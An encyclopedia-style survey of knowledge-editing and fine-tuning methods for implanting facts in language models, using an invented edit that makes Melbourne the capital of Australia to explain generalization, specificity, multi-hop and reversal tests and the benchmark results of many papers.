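# Training and editing methods designed to make implanted facts generalize

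## What it means for an implanted fact to generalize, and how that is tested

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The facts it can state are spread across billions of numerical weights, so nobody can look one up and correct it like a database entry. Because facts go out of date, models make mistakes, and retraining from scratch is expensive, researchers have worked since about 2020 on knowledge editing, also called model editing, which aims to make a trained model accept a single new statement. An implanted fact is such a statement, whether true or false. An edit is one change to the model, its prompt or its memory that is meant to implant one fact.

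Most editing methods can get a model to repeat an implanted statement. Generalization is harder, because the model must use the fact correctly in questions and tasks that differ from the training wording. Specificity, which many papers call locality, means that the edit doesn't change answers the fact should not affect. Most published measurements of generalization and specificity come from models with one to eight billion parameters, which were released between 2019 and 2024 and are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

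### One edit and its tests

The tests below use an invented edit, that the capital of Australia is Melbourne. The real capital is Canberra, so answers that agree with the edit are unlikely to come from the model's original training. The tests start with the training sentence and move progressively further from it, and the last two test specificity.

| Test | Question or task | Answer if the edit worked |
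|---|---|---|
| Verbatim completion | The capital of Australia is … | Melbourne |
| Paraphrase question | Which city is Australia's capital? | Melbourne |
| Multiple choice | Australia's capital is (a) Sydney, (b) Canberra, (c) Melbourne | (c) |
| Another language | Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ? | Melbourne |
| Reversal | Melbourne is the capital of which country? | Australia |
| Two-hop question | Which river runs through Australia's capital? | The Yarra |
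| Task that never names the fact | Plan a trip for a diplomat visiting foreign embassies in Australia | Flights and hotel in Melbourne |
| Specificity, same relation | What is the capital of New Zealand? | Wellington |
| Specificity, same city | In which state does Melbourne lie? | Victoria |

The river question is the simplest kind of multi-hop question, which requires combining the implanted fact with at least one other. The model has to use the edit to get from Australia to Melbourne, then use what it learned before the edit to get from Melbourne to the Yarra. The embassy task depends on an entailed fact, a statement that must be true, or becomes very likely, if the implanted fact is true. Embassies are usually in capitals, so if Melbourne were the capital, embassies in Australia would probably be there.

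It is not always clear whether an edit should change a related fact. If an edit makes Melbourne the capital of Australia, Parliament House could now be in Melbourne too, or Australia could have a parliament outside its capital. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that there is no clear automatic way to decide which facts an edit should change, and they test only facts within two steps of the edited one.

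The formal definitions in the literature are narrower than the table. In *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) write an edit as a pair (xₑ, yₑ), here the unfinished sentence and "Melbourne". Reliability requires the edited model to return yₑ for xₑ. Generality requires it to return yₑ for every input in a neighbourhood N(xₑ) of equivalent inputs. Locality requires it to keep its old output for every input outside that neighbourhood. Taken literally, these definitions place the river question outside N(xₑ), because its correct answer is not "Melbourne". Locality then requires the model to keep answering with the river of Canberra, the Molonglo. A model could therefore satisfy all three definitions and still hold inconsistent facts.

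### Why one probability can rise without its consequences

Next-token training makes given text more probable. For a sentence f with tokens x₁ … xₙ, the loss is

L(f) = −log p(f) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

and an optimizer nudges the weights, step after step, in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining does this on an enormous corpus; fine-tuning continues it on a small chosen one. Fine-tune on the Melbourne sentence and most of the gain comes from the last term. If the probability of "Melbourne" after "The capital of Australia is" climbs from 0.02 to 0.98, that term falls from 3.9 to 0.02. The Yarra appears nowhere in the sum. One possible update changes whatever the model draws on when it deals with Australia's capital in any context. Another merely makes "Melbourne" likely after those five words. Both bring the loss equally low.

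*COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) lists LoRA among the lightweight alternatives to full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, that leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory and limits how the weights can change. The loss is the same as in full fine-tuning, so it still contains nothing about the river.

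Locate-then-edit methods compute a targeted change instead of running ordinary fine-tuning. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best known, ROME. They first ran a model on a factual sentence, then ran it again with noise over the subject's name so that the answer failed, and then put single internal states from the clean run back into the noisy one. The states that did most to restore the answer sat in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and came mainly from the feed-forward blocks. ROME treats one weight matrix in such a block as a store that maps a key vector to a value vector. For the Melbourne edit the key k\* is the block's internal state at "Australia", averaged over several random preceding texts. Gradient descent then finds a value v\* that makes the model continue the sentence with "Melbourne", with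 a penalty for changing how it continues "Australia is a". A closed formula writes the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*.

C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to change other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT extends the method to many facts and several layers, and AlphaEdit adds a further constraint to protect existing knowledge. All these methods still choose v\* to produce one target after one kind of prompt. Meng and colleagues note that such edits work in only one direction, so the reversed fact needs a separate edit.

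*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested the consequences of edits by asking edited models two-hop questions and measuring the probability they gave to the edit target, which was never a sensible answer. In GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion weights, that probability averaged 0.27% before editing and 41% after ROME. The equivalent here would be a model that answers the river question with "Melbourne". The correct answer's probability also rose, from 5% to 18%, so the edit did generalize somewhat, but the correct answer was still less likely than the target. On questions about the same subject and a different relation, such as when Australia became a federation, the target's probability was 54%. On questions about other subjects and the same relation, such as New Zealand's capital, it was only 2.5%. ROME seems to have tied "Melbourne"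 to "Australia" more than to "capital of Australia".

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models with negation. Llama-3-8B was edited with nine locate-then-edit methods, then given the edit prompt with "not" added at the end, like "The capital of Australia is not". On a set of CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit produced the target 96% of the time after the ordinary prompt and 73% after the negated one. The paper concludes that all nine methods collapse on all four of its datasets, which is too strong for the negated prompt, because the Llama rates after "not" were only 4% to 8% on one dataset, WikiCounterfact. The main results also don't show how often an unedited model completes a negated sentence with its own original answer, so part of the effect may be an ordinary weakness with "not". The results of a second test, which asked edited models whether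 the new statement was true or false, are harder to explain away. The correct reply was "true", but AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B passed only 31% of these CounterFact tests, although it completed 86% of the prompts with the target. Answering the true/false question requires no second fact, so a test's distance from the training sentence is a poor guide to its difficulty.

### Turning answers into scores

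Studies often report four scores. Edit success, also called efficacy or reliability, is the share of edits that pass on the edit prompt itself. Paraphrase success is the share of paraphrased questions that pass. Specificity is the share of answers that stay the same on questions the edit should not affect. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of multi-hop questions for which the model gives the correct new answer.

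The criterion for a successful edit varies. Suppose an edit is meant to change a model's answer from "Canberra" to "Melbourne", and afterwards the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40, "Melbourne" 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.20. The edit succeeds under Meng and colleagues' rule for CounterFact, which requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. It fails under a rule based on the most probable answer or on generated text, because the model would answer "Sydney".

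Suppose an editor implants ten facts, one at a time, and each comes with one edit prompt, two paraphrase questions and ten specificity questions. If all ten edit prompts pass, 16 of the 20 paraphrases pass, and 60 of the 100 specificity questions keep their answers, the scores are 100%, 80% and 60%. Meng and colleagues combine them by the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/1.00 + 1/0.80 + 1/0.60), which is 76.6%, a little below the simple average of 80%. The gap between the two averages grows when one score is very low. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J on CounterFact scored 100% on edit success, 96.6% on paraphrases and 10.3% on specificity. Its simple average is 69%, but its harmonic mean is 25.5%, compared with 91.5% for ROME.

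Multi-hop accuracy can be counted per question or per case, because the usual benchmark words each case's question in three ways. Suppose ten edits produce 30 two-hop questions and the model answers nine correctly, spread over six edits. Accuracy per question is 30%, but accuracy per case is 60% under the common convention that one correct wording is enough. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports both figures. Many papers report only the higher, per-case figure.

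A model can also reach the correct final answer through the wrong steps. In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked the intermediate steps of models prompted to write out their reasoning. Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B got 27% of cases right, but its reasoning matched the expected chain of facts in only 6% of cases. For ROME, the figures were 15% and 6%.

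### The standard benchmarks

zsRE, the oldest of the four in regular use, began in 2017 as a question-answering dataset for extracting relations from text. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, each of 10,000 records contains a factual statement, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. The unrelated fact is nearly useless as a check on damage, because it can be about any subject and an edit mostly disturbs closely related facts. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on the unrelated facts before editing, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after each of seven editing methods, which varied in quality.

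Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to which the model initially assigns low probability, such as that the Louvre is in Rome. Each record also has two paraphrase prompts, ten neighbourhood prompts and three prompts for free text. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay true, such as other things in Paris. This method doesn't work for the Melbourne edit, because no other country has Canberra as its capital, and the New Zealand question is only a substitute. A more serious limitation is that the neighbourhood prompts change the subject but keep the relation. Zhang and colleagues found that ROME does little damage to facts of this kind, but it also damages other facts about the same subject, which CounterFact's prompts don't test.

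*MQuAKE* (2023) shifted testing to the consequences of an edit. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model's answer to whom the prime minister is married to should change too. Each case is a chain of facts, at least one of which changes. The main counterfactual set has 1,000 cases each of two, three and four hops. A second set of 1,868 cases, nearly all with two or three hops, uses real changes over time. Later users found that some cases contradict others when all the edits are applied together, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues used a version filtered for that reason. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) stressed the need for reliable multi-hop evaluation in the subtitle of *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*.

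MQuAKE also supplies the single questions behind each chain, so researchers can trace a failure. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separately scores the edited hop, rephrased (Australia's capital), the unedited hop (the river through Melbourne), and the two together. A model that fails only the combined question has both facts but does not combine them. The paper also separates 240 questions with the edited fact in the first hop from 359 with it in the second.

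Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits covers the widest range of consequences. They drew facts from Wikidata, a public database of subject–relation–object triples, and wrote rules by hand for what each relation implies. The abstract gives 5,000 edits, but the data section lists 4,000, made up of 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test questions of six types.

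| Type | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by the logic of the relation change | Melbourne is the capital of which country? |
| Compositionality I | The edit combines with a fact about the new object | Which river runs through Australia's capital? |
| Compositionality II | The edit combines with a fact that leads to its subject | What is the capital of the country where Sydney lies? |
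| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under another name | What is the capital of the Commonwealth of Australia? |
| Preservation | Where a relation has several objects, the others survive | After an edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Tyka Nelson is still his sister |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject survive | What is Australia's currency? |

Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues discard failed edits and questions that the model could not answer beforehand. The second filter is fair because a model cannot name the river that runs through a capital if it never learned about the river. But the filtering also means that each editor is scored on a different set of questions. Editors that changed weights averaged between 38% and 66%, on models of the GPT-2 to LLaMA generation. Their scores on subject aliasing were never below 86.8%. On logical generalization,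 ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have far more facts attached.

None of the four benchmarks contains anything like the diplomat's trip, and broader tests of belief arrived mainly with work on synthetic documents. A separate offshoot of zsRE covers other languages. COMPKE, by Cheng and colleagues, adds 11,924 questions that have several correct answers or involve conditions and intersections. An example is naming the places where two films were both shot, after an edit has changed the locations of one.

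### Two ways to overstate generalization

Editing researchers long scored answers token by token while feeding the model the correct preceding tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. This can give a model partial credit for an answer it would not produce on its own. For example, if the correct answer is Melbourne, tokenized as "Mel" and "bourne", an edited model generating freely might begin with "Can" and finish with "Canberra". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator marks the first token wrong but still supplies "Mel", so the model predicts "bourne" and scores 50%.

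*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such evaluation habits affect results. The study collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited in the correct answers to questions a model had got wrong. The edited model then answered freely, and another model judged its answers. Six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Fine-tuning a restricted part of the network did best at 61%, ROME reached 58.5%, and GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added module, scored 1.2%.

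In that paper's controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8B, cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer inflated scores more than teacher forcing did, although the abstract emphasizes teacher forcing. With bare questions, dropping teacher forcing lowered ROME's score only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%, and the fine-tuned model's from 100% to 20.2%. The text after the correct words was repetitive, irrelevant or contradictory. Adding task instructions to the prompt narrowed the gap, with ROME falling from 78.3% to 55.6%. Some of these failures occurred because the model didn't stop after a correct answer, so 38.5% is better read as the share of usable answers than as the share of facts the models had learned. It is still much closer to what a user would see than the inflated scores are.

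An average score can also mislead if it includes questions that a model can answer by copying from the edit sentence. After the Melbourne edit, the correct answer to both the subject-aliasing question and the compositionality II question is "Melbourne", which appears in that sentence. A model that outputs "Melbourne" whenever Australia comes up passes both. Copying cannot supply the answer to a question like the one about the river. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that about three in ten of their RippleEdits test questions had answers that could be copied, and they scored these separately from the rest.

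The split changes how to interpret the results of plain training, which here updated every weight of Llama-3.2-1B on the edit sentence using the next-token loss given earlier. Among questions whose answers should reflect the edit, accuracy on the copyable ones rose from 11.6% to 76.0%, while accuracy on the rest fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. If the two kinds were pooled, weighted by their numbers, accuracy would rise from about 10% to 39%. That would look like a fourfold gain in generalization, although all of it comes from questions whose answers appeared in the edit sentence.

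## Rewording the fact and changing its format

Fine-tuning on a single sentence can succeed by making "Melbourne" likely after five particular words and nowhere else. The cheapest remedy is augmentation, which means adding generated variants or consequences of a fact to the training data. In the simplest kind, every added text states the same fact in other words or in another format. For the Melbourne edit, the additions might include:

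- the sentence "Australia has its capital in Melbourne"
- the sentence "Anyone visiting the Australian capital should book a hotel in Melbourne"
- the question "Which city is Australia's capital?" with the answer "Melbourne"
- the question "Is Australia's capital Sydney, Canberra or Melbourne?" with the same answer

The loss now contains a separate term for predicting "Melbourne" after each wording. An update that affects only one wording lowers one of those terms, while an update to whatever the model uses to recall Australia's capital lowers all of them. Training won't necessarily produce the broader update, because a model with billions of weights has room to memorize each wording separately.

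### One biography or five

Much of the later work starts from an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They wrote six-sentence biographies, drawing each sentence from about 50 templates, and trained a small GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights only on these. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

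| Biographies per person | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five different sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly, mostly those about birth dates, which always came right after the name. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Translating the biographies into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%, though Allen-Zhu and Li report this only in a footnote.

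To find where the model stored a person's employer, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to predict the employer from the model's internal state at successive points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy was about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding sentences together, so a question containing only the person's name provided little of the context needed to recall it. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly from a point just after the person's name, before the text had mentioned any of them.

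A model taught only one fact about a name may give that fact in answer to other questions about the name, as happened with ROME's edits. Each invented person had six attributes, so the model had to learn which one a question was about. A set of Melbourne sentences pairs "Australia" with a single answer, so training on it doesn't discourage the model from giving that answer to other questions about Australia.

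The 9.7% is also a poor guide to how pretrained models perform. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, ran a similar test on pretrained models with 1,000 invented people. After training on one biography per person and on questions about half of the people, LLaMA 2 7B correctly answered 89.6% of questions about the rest, and Qwen 2 1.5B correctly answered 52.8%. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest why. When they gave some people many varied biographies, accuracy also rose for people who had only one. Ordinary pretraining data describes famous people and places in many different ways, so a pretrained model has probably already learned to attach facts to names.

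Allen-Zhu and Li recommended rewriting pretraining data on a large scale. Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) credits augmentation with some of its model's gains in factual knowledge. It adds that methods that worked in short continued-pretraining runs needed substantial revision before they helped in full pretraining.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as an editor

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, tested whether better training data could bring ordinary fine-tuning level with locate-then-edit methods. They started by computing the loss on the answer only. If π is the prompt and o the answer, the loss is

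L = −Σ log p(o | π),

summed over all training examples. For the Melbourne sentence, this keeps the term for "Melbourne" and drops the terms for the words before it, so no part of the update goes into making the prompt itself more likely.

They then added 15 "paraphrases" per edit, each consisting of random text generated by the unedited model followed by the original prompt, unchanged, as in "The present invention relates. The capital of Australia is Melbourne." Finally, they added 20 unrelated facts per edit, with the answers the model should keep giving, to protect specificity. For 10,000 edits, this made 360,000 examples. Training GPT-J on them with LoRA took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs, or six to seven GPU-seconds per edit.

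The table gives their results on CounterFact, with all 10,000 edits made at once. PMET is another locate-then-edit method. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| … plus paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
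| … plus unrelated facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 | 86.2 |

Paraphrases had almost no effect on specificity, while the unrelated facts nearly doubled it. Training only three of the model's layers, without LoRA, raised the combined score further, to 91.1. For single edits to the smaller GPT-2 XL, ROME still scored higher on CounterFact, at 89.2 compared with 83.1.

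On zsRE the fine-tuned model has a larger lead over MEMIT, with a combined score of 62.0 against 50.8, but most of that lead comes from its higher specificity score. The fine-tuned model answered 35.6% of the unrelated questions correctly, more than the 27.0% for the unedited GPT-J, apparently because fine-tuning on thousands of zsRE questions had taught it the benchmark's style of answer. If its specificity were 26.6%, the same as MEMIT's, its combined score would be 51.8.

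Adding random text before a prompt can teach a model to ignore what comes before the prompt, but it doesn't change how the question is worded. Gangadhar and Stratos therefore also tested 1,266 recent facts from RippleEdits, using prompts reworded by GPT-3.5. Their method passed 84.6% of the reworded prompts, compared with 80.2% for MEMIT. However, the changes in wording were small, such as shortening "The name of the position held by" to "The position held by".

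The edited model's free text was much worse than these scores suggest, because CounterFact's scores only compare the probabilities of the old and new answers. On CounterFact, a measure of how varied the model's word sequences were fell from 622 to 352, and the similarity of its text to reference passages fell from 29.4 to 5.2. Adding an ordinary next-token loss on random Wikipedia text, with a weight of 0.1, brought these back to 609 and 29.2 and lowered the combined score by only 1.7 points. MEMIT still did better on both, at 620 and 40.1.

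Fine-tuning has since become more competitive with specialized editors. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation to flawed implementations. The paper's version, which trains only selected parts of the network, outperformed the best specialized editors and handled 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion parameters.

### Questions or articles

Paraphrasing a news story leaves it in the format of a news story, but users mostly ask questions. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned nearly 700 copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash with LoRA to measure how much the format of the training text matters. They began with the usual method, training a model on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024, after its original training data ended. The model then correctly answered only 11% of questions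 about the articles.

They then invented facts about real and fictional subjects and wrote each one in several formats, including direct question-answer pairs, longer conversations, encyclopedia-style articles and worked reasoning problems. Each fact had about 10,000 characters of text in each format. They used six kinds of test, ranging from direct questions to filling in a blank in an article to solving problems that require the fact but never mention it. They kept a test question only if the model had answered it correctly five times out of five with the information in its prompt, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain later failures.

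Models usually did best when the test resembled the training format, but training on question-answer pairs beat training on articles even when the test was to fill in or complete an article. Models trained on articles scored low on every test, and lowest on direct questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble directly recalling a fact it learned deep inside a document. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier results, since a model can attach a fact in the middle of an article to the many sentences before it, while a short question contains little besides the subject's name.

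Numbers were harder to implant than categories. A model trained on the fact that a campaign had 578 donors answered 912, which has the right number of digits but is otherwise a guess. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew in proportion. The same patterns appeared in both sizes of Gemini, so they are unlikely to be quirks of very small models, although Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024.

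*PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) combined paraphrases with questions. The researchers took 128 Japanese entertainment news stories that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not have seen, and had GPT-4.1 mini write 200 paraphrases and 50 question-answer pairs for each. Each round of training had three stages. The model first trained on the paraphrases with the next-token loss, then on the questions with the loss on the answer only. Finally, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the answer the model had just produced. The researchers then tested the model on new questions about the same stories, and used those questions for training in the next round.

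Accuracy rose from 2% to 54% after one round and peaked at 68%. With 500 questions per story, it reached 82% in the second round. Cutting the questions to a tenth lowered the best score from 68% to 49%, while cutting the paraphrases to a tenth lowered it only to 63%. Each score is based on 100 questions, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The paraphrases were still necessary. Without the paraphrase stage, the model reached 29% after six rounds, which took about 168 minutes on one GPU by the paper's timings. One complete round, including the paraphrase stage, reached 54% in 80 minutes. These times exclude data generation.

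The 82% is best read as success on paraphrased questions. The stories were at most about 500 characters long, so 500 questions about one story must repeat each other, and the same generator produced the test questions from the same text.

### Paraphrase errors and damage to other knowledge

A model that writes paraphrases can change a date or a name, and training then implants the mistake. Yamamoto and Kawahara instructed their generator to keep names, numbers and dates unchanged. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by varying only the formatting. They put quotation marks, asterisks or brackets around the text, indented it, placed a pound sign in front of it or inserted extra spaces.

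They combined this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM first moves the weights θ a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss L fastest, to θ + ρ∇L/‖∇L‖. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, but it requires two gradient computations per step.

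The table shows how many questions about the invented people Qwen 2 1.5B answered exactly, before any fine-tuning on questions. All runs had the same number of training steps.

| Training text | Standard | With formatting changes | With SAM | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 7.1% | 24.3% | 19.7% | 43.2% |
| Three wordings | 24.9% | 54.9% | 52.8% | 74.9% |

Changing the format of one wording helped about as much as adding two paraphrases, which is surprising because it adds no new words. Some of the gain probably comes from helping the model recall facts it had already stored. When the model also trained on questions about half the people, the gap between using and not using formatting changes on one wording shrank to 5.1 points (52.8% against 57.9%). On a second dataset, of film descriptions, the gains were at most 7.3 points. Randomly inserting, deleting and swapping words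 reduced accuracy from 7.1% to zero.

Training on extra paraphrases can also damage what a model already knows. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 3,000 question-answer pairs it had got wrong, with zero, one or ten paraphrases of each question. The model learned 98%, 97% and 99% of 3,000 new facts, respectively. These figures don't measure generalization, because the test reused the training questions.

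The training had large side effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and reasoning, the original model scored 67.7%. After training on 3,000 facts, it scored 57.9% without paraphrases, 60.5% with one per question and 44.1% with ten. Every run made ten passes over its data, so using ten paraphrases meant eleven times as much training as using none, and the lower score could come from the paraphrases, the extra training or both. With 100 facts or fewer, ten paraphrases made little difference to the MMLU score. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the test questions, while the trained models almost never declined. After training on only ten facts, one model answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times.

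Mixing in facts the model already knew gave some protection, much as unrelated facts had for Gangadhar and Stratos. In the runs with 3,000 new facts, adding one known fact per new fact raised the MMLU score from 57.9% to 62.3% but reduced the share of new facts learned from 98% to 92%. With ten known facts per new fact, the model learned only 48% of the new facts in the same ten passes.

PASTA did less damage, but the damage grew with training. In the version with 50 questions per story, the model's score on a Japanese conversation benchmark fell from 4.42 to 4.21 after two rounds and to 3.81 after seven. That 14% drop is large, though Yamamoto and Kawahara call the loss minimal, and most of it came after the second round, when further training added almost nothing to accuracy.

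### What more wordings do for the Melbourne edit

Rewording changes the text before the answer but not the answer. Every added example for the Melbourne edit trains the model to produce "Melbourne", so the model is most likely to improve on tests where it has to name Australia's capital more or less directly.

| Test | Correct answer | Likely effect of more wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase question | Melbourne | Large gain |
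| Multiple choice | (c) Melbourne | Gain, especially if some training questions offer options |
| Question in French | Melbourne | Possible gain if some training texts are in French |
| Reversal | Australia | None, unless some wordings put Melbourne first |
| River through the capital | The Yarra | Little |
| Diplomat's trip | Flights and hotel in Melbourne | Little |
| Capital of New Zealand | Wellington | Possible damage, which unrelated facts can limit |
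| State in which Melbourne lies | Victoria | Possible damage |

The model fails the reversal question because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, training it to produce name B after name A does not train it to produce A after B.

For the diplomat's trip, the closest evidence is the reasoning test of Zhao and colleagues, in which the implanted fact is necessary or helpful for solving each problem but is never the answer. Question-answer training, the best or nearly the best format on every other test, did poorly there. Training on worked problems that used the fact did better, but accuracy remained fairly low, and this training lowered accuracy on direct questions. Models that could state a fact when asked often failed to use it in a longer argument.

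Specificity requires a different kind of example. The unrelated facts that Gangadhar and Stratos used were mostly about other subjects, as in the New Zealand question. A careful training set for this edit would also include true sentences about Australia that aren't about its capital, such as one about its currency.

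## Training the fact in both directions

A model trained on 30 phrasings of the Melbourne edit may still be unable to say which country has Melbourne as its capital if all 30 name Australia first. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and measured it with facts about invented celebrities. They stated 30 facts with the name always before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another 30 with the description always first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements reverse. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on this data and asked it new questions.

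| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name about the same probability as a random name from the set. The result was the same with smaller models, other training settings and a dataset more than ten times larger. However, models could reverse the statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure applies to facts learned in training.

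Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. The Melbourne edit has a similar weakness, because a model that already associates Melbourne with Australia might answer the reversal question correctly without having learned anything from the edit.

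### The term missing from the loss

For "The capital of Australia is Melbourne", the next-token loss includes these two terms:

−log p(Australia | The capital of) − log p(Melbourne | The capital of Australia is)

The reversal question depends on p(Australia | Melbourne is the capital of), which isn't in the sum. The loss includes a term for predicting "Australia", but "Melbourne" hasn't appeared yet at that point in the sentence.

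If A is the country and B the capital, probability theory gives p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B), so a large rise in p(B | A) should normally raise p(A | B) too. But a language model computes each of these probabilities by processing a different text, and nothing in its design forces the results to satisfy the equation. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a gradient update may add information about Melbourne to the model's representation of Australia without adding information about Australia to its representation of Melbourne. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proof that, as a simplified one-layer model is trained, the forward probability approaches one while the reverse probability never rises above chance.

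### Three ways to supply it

Each remedy adds text in which the model must predict "Australia" when its context already contains "Melbourne." In the table, a slash stands for a separator token and a blank for masked text.

| Method | Text added for the Melbourne edit |
|---|---|
| Inverse statement | Melbourne is the capital of Australia |
| Reverse training, word by word | Melbourne is Australia of capital The |
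| Reverse training, random segments | Melbourne / Australia is / The capital of |
| Masked fine-tuning | The capital of ____ is Melbourne. The capital of Australia is Melbourne. |

**Writing the inverse statement** is the simplest method. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. A model wrote ten paraphrases of each article that kept the order of the information and ten that changed it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28% on reversed questions after training on the articles alone, 40% with same-order paraphrases and 63% with reordered ones. Across all four models tested, reordered paraphrases raised scores over same-order ones by 21 to 23 points on reversed questions and by at most five on forward ones.

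*Rethinking the Reversal Curse of LLMs* applies the same idea to question-answer pairs. Lampinen and colleagues and Deductive Closure Training generate a fact's implications, which can also improve reversal. All these methods need a model or a person to write extra text for every fact, since Berglund and colleagues found that showing 30 facts in both orders did not help models reverse the others.

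**Reverse training** reorders existing text mechanically, so no new text has to be written. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in its normal order and once reversed. The reversed copy works somewhat like a second language, and what the model learns from it has to carry over to ordinary English.

Reversing single words breaks up names. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model never practises producing the name in the right order. One fix is to detect names and keep them intact. Another is to cut the text at random into segments of up to 25 tokens and reverse only the order of the segments. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights gave these results on reversed questions:

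| Fine-tuning | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed in random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact doesn't help with descriptions, because they are long phrases that the reversal still scrambles. Accuracy on forward questions barely changed.

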